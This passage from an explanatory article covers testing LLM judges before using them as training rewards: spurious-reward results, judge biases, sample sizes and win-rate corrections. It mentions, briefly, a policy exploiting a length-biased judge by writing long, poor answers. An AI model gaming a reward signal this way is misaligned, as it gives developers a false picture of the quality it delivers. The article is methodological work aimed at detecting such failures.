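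No automatic check caught the problem. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed only after training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), the company's announcement of the work, gives the same account. Both documents suggest letting any rater stop the training, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can stop production by pulling a cord. The raters were reading the model's output throughout, so with such a mechanism they could have stopped the run while the researchers slept.

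### Models that improved on wrong rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that seemed to contradict the idea that a wrong reward makes a model worse. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points with random rewards, 24.1 points with rewards for matching an incorrect answer, and 29.1 points with correct rewards.

Random rewards have a J of zero, so the theory predicts no systematic change. With incorrect labels, a right answer earns nothing and a particular wrong one earns a reward. If the model sometimes gives that wrong answer, J is negative and accuracy should fall.

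Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with spurious rewards, and that Qwen's gains on MATH-500 largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics competition. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the MATH-500 gains.

*Spurious Rewards* explains this as GRPO favouring whatever the model already tends to do. The algorithm limits how far an update can move each token's probability, for example to within 20 per cent of its old value. A token with a probability of 0.5 can then move between 0.4 and 0.6. A token at 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the limit restricts only decreases. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but the limit blocks some of the downward pushes on high-probability tokens, so the model's habits get stronger. Qwen2.5-Math had a habit of reasoning in code, which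 Shao and colleagues think helped it with these problems. Rad and colleagues' equation omits this effect because it is negligible when each update is small.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the habit was recalling memorised answers. Given the first 60 per cent of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, so it had probably seen the problems before. On newly generated ten-step calculations, which it could not have memorised, random rewards did not meaningfully improve its performance. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the same effect in Qwen's layers and proposes that spurious rewards switch the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

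Memorisation may not explain all the gains from spurious rewards, since Gupta and Joshi also cite such gains in models outside the Qwen family. The work they cite attributes these gains to the model's strength and finds that the bias from GRPO's limit is too small to act as a training signal. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise concludes that random rewards with this limit mainly change how varied the model's outputs are.

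Part of the improvement may also come from a low starting score. Qwen-Math is very sensitive to prompt wording, so a poor prompt can make the untrained model look weaker than it is. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained to reason should at least beat the untrained model prompted with a few worked examples.

Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute unresolved. But in each of these explanations, the higher score comes from something the model could already do, so none requires the wrong rewards to have taught it mathematics. When Rad and colleagues trained another Qwen model on random rewards in their Python experiment, it gained only 0.6 points.

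## How to test a judge before using it as a reward

A judge with a negative J trains a model in the wrong direction, so a developer should measure J before training starts. One overall figure is not enough. A judge can be right on 70 per cent of pairs and still prefer the worse answer on one kind of pair. The following checks need a few hundred pairs with reliable labels:

1. Run the judge on pairs with an obvious winner, to test the labels and the program that reads the verdicts.
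2. Show the judge every other pair in both orders.
3. Count right, wrong, tied and contradictory results separately.
4. Split the results by whether length or style favours the better answer.
5. Ask for the opposite quality on the same pairs, and see whether the verdicts reverse.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on answers written by the policy, which is the usual name for the model being trained.

### Obvious pairs

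A pair with an obvious winner might contain a correct answer and a reply to an unrelated question. Twenty such pairs are enough to reveal a complete reversal of the labels or the verdicts.

The same run shows how many verdicts the program can't read. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash judged 300 safety cases, but only 245 results were usable because of parsing failures. Counting unreadable verdicts as wrong can push a score below 50 per cent, and dropping them may remove the harder pairs, so they need their own column in the results. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) also checks for missing scores, scores outside the scale and scores that never vary.

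Ties can also inflate a judge's measured accuracy. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight decision models, which return only probabilities. Three of the eight always return the first answer when both answers have equal probability. If the test set lists the better answer first, every such tie counts as correct.

The labels used to test a judge should come from checkable facts or from people who agree with each other. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when human raters disagree, comparing a judge with their pooled label often makes the judge look as good as a person or better.

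### A worked example

The figures in this table are invented. A judge has compared 400 pairs in both orders, and in 120 of them the worse answer is longer.

| Kind of pair | Pairs | Right | Wrong | Tied | Contradictory | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer is longer | 280 | 220 | 24 | 10 | 26 | 85% |
| Worse answer is longer (conflict pairs) | 120 | 32 | 68 | 6 | 14 | 35% |
| All | 400 | 252 | 92 | 16 | 40 | 70% |

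*Invented data. "Right", "wrong" and "tied" mean the same result in both orders. Tied and contradictory pairs count as half right.*

J is 0.7 when the better answer is longer and −0.3 on the conflict pairs. The overall J of 0.4, which corresponds to 70 per cent accuracy, makes the judge look usable despite its below-chance score on the conflict pairs. Position bias can't explain that low score, because the judge picked the same wrong answer in both orders on 68 conflict pairs and the same right answer on only 32. Random guessing would get 32 or fewer of those 100 pairs right about twice in 10,000 attempts.

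The formula in the first section implies that this judge follows length half the time and is right on 70 per cent of the pairs it judges by content. Its overall accuracy would fall below 50 per cent if more than 70 per cent of the pairs were conflict pairs. A policy trained on its verdicts could cause this by learning to write long, poor answers.

The split is better evidence of a length bias than the surface-confound score is, but it isn't proof, because the conflict pairs might be harder for some other reason. To check, the developer has to change an answer's length and keep everything else about it the same.

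### How many pairs to test

Suppose the developer wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a judge is below 50 per cent, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if the judge is only guessing. If the judge's true accuracy is a, the number of pairs needed is about

n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(a(1 − a))) / (0.5 − a)]²

| True accuracy | Independent pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 37 |
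| 35% | 67 |
| 40% | 153 |
| 45% | 616 |
| 48% | about 3,900 |

*One-sided 5 per cent test with 80 per cent power.*

The required number of pairs counts only conflict pairs, the kind under suspicion. If they make up 30 per cent of a test set, getting 153 of them takes about 510 pairs in total. A pair shown in both orders counts once. A developer who checks five surface features should use a stricter significance threshold for each, such as 1 per cent instead of 5. At that threshold, showing that a judge with 40 per cent accuracy is below chance takes about 250 conflict pairs.

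Before approving a judge, the developer should show that it is above 50 per cent on the conflict pairs. Failing to show that it is below 50 per cent is not enough, because the sample may be too small. Showing that it is above 50 per cent takes 153 pairs if its true accuracy is 60 per cent and 616 if it is 55, the same numbers as for a judge equally far below 50 per cent.

Published test suites can be much smaller than this. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) describe a free tool from the research organisation RAND. They try it with 10 to 16 original items per benchmark to limit cost and manual review. On ten items, a judge's score is significantly below chance at the 5 per cent level only if it gets at most one right.

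### Editing answers to isolate a bias

Few ordinary test sets contain enough conflict pairs, but a developer can make more by editing answers. *BabelJudge* (2026) does this by appending repeated sentences, which makes an answer longer and worse in any language. A judge that prefers the padded version is rewarding length. Dev and colleagues also rewrite answers to break the judging criteria, which should change the verdict. They then check that the verdict stays the same when they paraphrase answers or alter their spacing. For reward models, *Reward Auditor* (2025) changes the user's prompt, such as with odd punctuation or an irrelevant username, and also makes answers longer and more structured.

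A faulty edit creates a bad test item, which can make the judge look wrong. *MAWILE* (2026), a workbench for inspecting judges, checks the edited versions and discards faulty ones before testing the judge. Dev and colleagues had people review their items. A model had edited 16 records of an AI agent's work to make them break the rules, and reviewers had to change 14 of them.

Developers should test the edit on each answer in turn, because a judge may dislike the feature they expect it to like. Lukassen and colleagues added invented citations to answers. The typical decision model's accuracy rose from 66 to 81 per cent when the worse answer had the citation, and fell to 41 per cent when the better one did. A test that added citations only to worse answers would have made this bias look like good judgement.

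Tone had the largest effect. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone, such as angry or cheerful, lowered the typical accuracy from 99 to 42 per cent. Some of that fall may be justified. Both answers in these pairs were correct, and one was labelled better because it was clearer, so an emotional rewrite may have removed its advantage.

Some verdicts also change without any edit. Solar Decide, one of the decision models, changed about one verdict in ten when given the same chat prompt twice. Lukassen and colleagues therefore subtract the share of verdicts that change on a repeat from the share that change after an edit. If 15 per cent change after padding and 10 per cent change on a repeat, padding accounts for about 5 percentage points.

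### Asking for the opposite quality

For the fifth check, the developer keeps both answers and changes the question, for instance from "which is more concise?" to "which is more detailed?" A judge that ignores the question will do well on one version and badly on the other, as with the Normal and Negation pairs.

Rewording the question without changing its meaning is a useful addition to the reversal test, but can't replace it. Weng and colleagues point out that a judge that ignores its rules would look perfectly stable under any rewording. When they switched four judges between strict and lenient versions of a safety policy, 32 to 71 per cent of the verdicts changed, nearly all in the expected direction, so the judges were responding to the policy. But rewording the policy without changing its meaning also changed up to 9.1 per cent of the verdicts, beyond those that changed on a repeat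 run. This is a reason to settle the wording before testing a judge and keep it when using the judge as a reward.

### The policy's own answers

A judge's J depends on which model's answers it is judging. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large mark single answers to biology questions as correct or incorrect. Its J was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. The 95 per cent interval for Gemma ran from −0.06 to 0.25, so the judge may have been useless on Gemma's answers, and a developer who tested it only on Qwen's would have missed this.

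The developer should have the policy answer some of the training prompts and get those answers labelled. To preview the effect of training, the developer can generate, say, 16 answers to each prompt and label the one the judge ranks highest. If the top-ranked answers are worse than the policy's average answer, the judge is already rewarding the wrong thing. The developer should repeat the test during training, as the policy's answers change, and whenever the provider updates the judge.

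For a judge that accepts or rejects single answers, the developer needs both error rates as well as the accuracy. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 vision-language judges on whether AI agents had completed tasks on a computer. About 30 per cent of the attempts in the hard part of the test had succeeded. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 98.8 per cent of the successes and 98.5 per cent of the failures. Its accuracy of 31.1 per cent might suggest that its verdicts were inverted, but its J, the difference between those two acceptance rates, was 0.003, so it could hardly tell successes from failures. None of the 27 judges had a negative J. The best was right on 69.7 per cent of the attempts, the same as a judge that rejected every attempt.

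Other summary measures can hide the same difference. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that check whether a cited source supports a claim. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B had similar F1 scores, 0.67 and 0.65 (F1 combines the share of accepted claims that are supported with the share of supported claims that are accepted). But GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18 per cent of the supported claims, while GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47 per cent. A policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as its judge would often get no reward for a good citation and might learn to cite less.

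### From pattern to cause

| Where the score is low | Likely cause | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere, including obvious pairs | Reversed labels or output | Read some raw verdicts beside the answers |
| Only on conflict pairs | Surface bias | Edit that feature alone, on each answer in turn |
| Only under strict two-order scoring | Position bias | Compare pairs right in both orders with pairs wrong in both |
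| Under one set of instructions | Wrong criterion | Make the criterion explicit, or use another judge for it |
| Only where the judge would give the wrong answer itself | Shared mistake | Supply a reference answer from a reliable source |
| Only on a set that somebody filtered for errors | Adversarial filtering | Test on pairs from before the filter |

A judge can have several of these faults at once. Unstable verdicts can also produce the result in the third row, but a judge that reverses on clearly more than half of the pairs has a position bias and is not just noisy. If a judge fails only on the policy's answers, the developer should split those answers the same way, since the policy may produce more conflict pairs than the original test set did.

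### When reversing the verdicts works

Reversing every verdict turns an accuracy of 5 per cent into 95 per cent. This is the right repair if a program has swapped A and B or somebody has stored the labels backwards, because the error then affects every pair in the same way. Correcting the faulty line of code is safer than adding a second reversal further on, because if a colleague later fixes the original error, the second reversal will invert a good judge's verdicts.

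Surface bias is different because it makes the judge wrong on some pairs and right on others. Reversing every verdict in the worked example would raise the judge's accuracy from 35 to 65 per cent on conflict pairs, but lower it from 85 to 15 per cent on the other pairs and from 70 to 30 per cent overall.

Reversing only the conflict pairs would give 79 per cent overall. But finding them requires knowing which answer is worse, which is what the judge is supposed to determine.

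Reversing a judge's verdicts could work if its criterion is inverted, for example if it always prefers the more detailed answer and the task always calls for the shorter one. It would fail as soon as some prompts called for detail. LLaMA-2-70B picked the helpful answer whether or not the user wanted one, so its reversed verdicts would be wrong whenever the user did.

### Correcting a measured win rate

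After training, a developer may want to know how often the new model's answers beat the old model's, and may use a judge to find out. Known error rates make it possible to correct the judge's figure. Here T, also called the sensitivity, is the share of the new model's true wins that the judge recognises, and 1 − F, the specificity, is the share of its true losses that the judge recognises. If the new model really wins a share w of the comparisons, then

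measured win rate = Tw + F(1 − w) = F + Jw

Solving for w gives

w = (measured win rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A measured win rate can be corrected for the judge's errors by subtracting the false positive rate (1 − specificity) and dividing by J (sensitivity + specificity − 1). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, a measured win rate of 60 per cent becomes (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.6, or 50 per cent, which means the two models are equal and the judge's errors made one look better.

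Dividing by J also magnifies every error. If J is 0.04, a change of one point in the measured win rate moves the corrected one by 25 points. The error rates are estimates too, and the uncertainty they add grows quickly as J shrinks:

| J | Margin of error on the corrected win rate |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | ±5 points |
| 0.6 | ±9 |
| 0.2 | ±34 |
| 0.1 | ±69 |

*Calculated from the variance formula in Lee and colleagues for a true win rate of 50 per cent, unlimited judge verdicts, equal sensitivity and specificity, and 200 human labels split evenly between wins and losses. The margins are for 95 per cent confidence.*

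The same 200 human labels alone would give a margin of error of about 7 points. For two evenly matched models, adding the judge improves on this only if J is above about 0.71, which requires an accuracy of at least 85 per cent. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena votes met this threshold, but GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval.

When J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is below zero, the correction changes sign, and a higher measured win rate means a worse model. For example, if sensitivity and specificity are both 0.4, J is −0.2, and a model that really wins 80 per cent of comparisons gets a measured win rate of 44 per cent. The formula still converts 44 back into 80. Lee and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that J is positive.

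That assumption is dangerous when J is close to zero. Suppose the true sensitivity and specificity are both 0.48, so J is −0.04, but both are estimated at 0.52 from a small sample of labels. A model that really wins 75 per cent of comparisons then has a measured win rate of 49 per cent and a corrected win rate of 25 per cent. With 200 labels, the standard error of J is about 0.07, so an estimate with the wrong sign would be common.

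In the biology test, Fiedler found that Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts on both models with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++, which relies mainly on the human labels when J is small, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead at 14.9 points. When J is this low, collecting more human labels helps more than using a better formula.

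### Screening without labels

Labels are expensive, so developers often compare judges with each other instead of with labels. When two judges must choose A or B and disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 40 per cent of pairs, their average accuracy must be between 20 and 80 per cent, whatever the labels are. This range is always symmetrical around 50 per cent, so disagreement shows that at least one judge makes mistakes, but not whether the judges are mostly right or mostly wrong.

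Agreement has the same weakness. If two judges make independent errors, they agree with probability

(1 + J₁J₂) / 2

You can't tell from agreement alone whether judges score above or below chance. Two independent judges that are each right 80 per cent of the time agree on 68 per cent of pairs, and so do two that are each right 20 per cent of the time. Each judge's J is 0.6 in the first case and −0.6 in the second, but agreement depends on the product of the two Js, which is 0.36 in both. Adding judges or dropping the assumption of independence doesn't help, because reversing every label changes each judge's accuracy from a to 1 − a without changing any verdict, so a panel that is always right can produce the same data as one that is always wrong.

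*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends the argument from disagreement to verdicts that include ties. GPT-4 and a group of human graders compared 25 pairs from MT-Bench, and the paper concludes that no set of labels would let both be more than half right on each of the three verdicts. But the published counts do allow one. If A is better on 5 pairs, B is better on 15 and the other 5 are ties, GPT-4 could be right on 4, 10 and 5 of them respectively, and the human graders on 4, 15 and 3. The reasoning behind the alarm is sound, but this example should not have triggered it. Even a justified alarm doesn't show which judge is at fault.

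Label-free checks are more useful for deciding what people should review. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) collects 30 verdicts on each LLMBar pair, from five judges under six conditions that include swapped answers and stricter instructions. If the verdicts on a pair split, that pair is a good one to send to a person. Unanimous verdicts are harder to interpret, because judges often make the same mistakes. *JuryProbe* (2026) therefore looks for claims on which a panel's agreement is risky to trust, and sends them to be checked against sources. DeShong and colleagues use agreement only to choose which judges experts should test first, and leave it to the experts to assess accuracy.

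A few labelled pairs are enough to show whether a judge generally prefers the better answer or the worse one. A panel that gets nine out of ten obvious pairs right is not wholly inverted, but it could still be inverted on conflict pairs, so those need their own labels.
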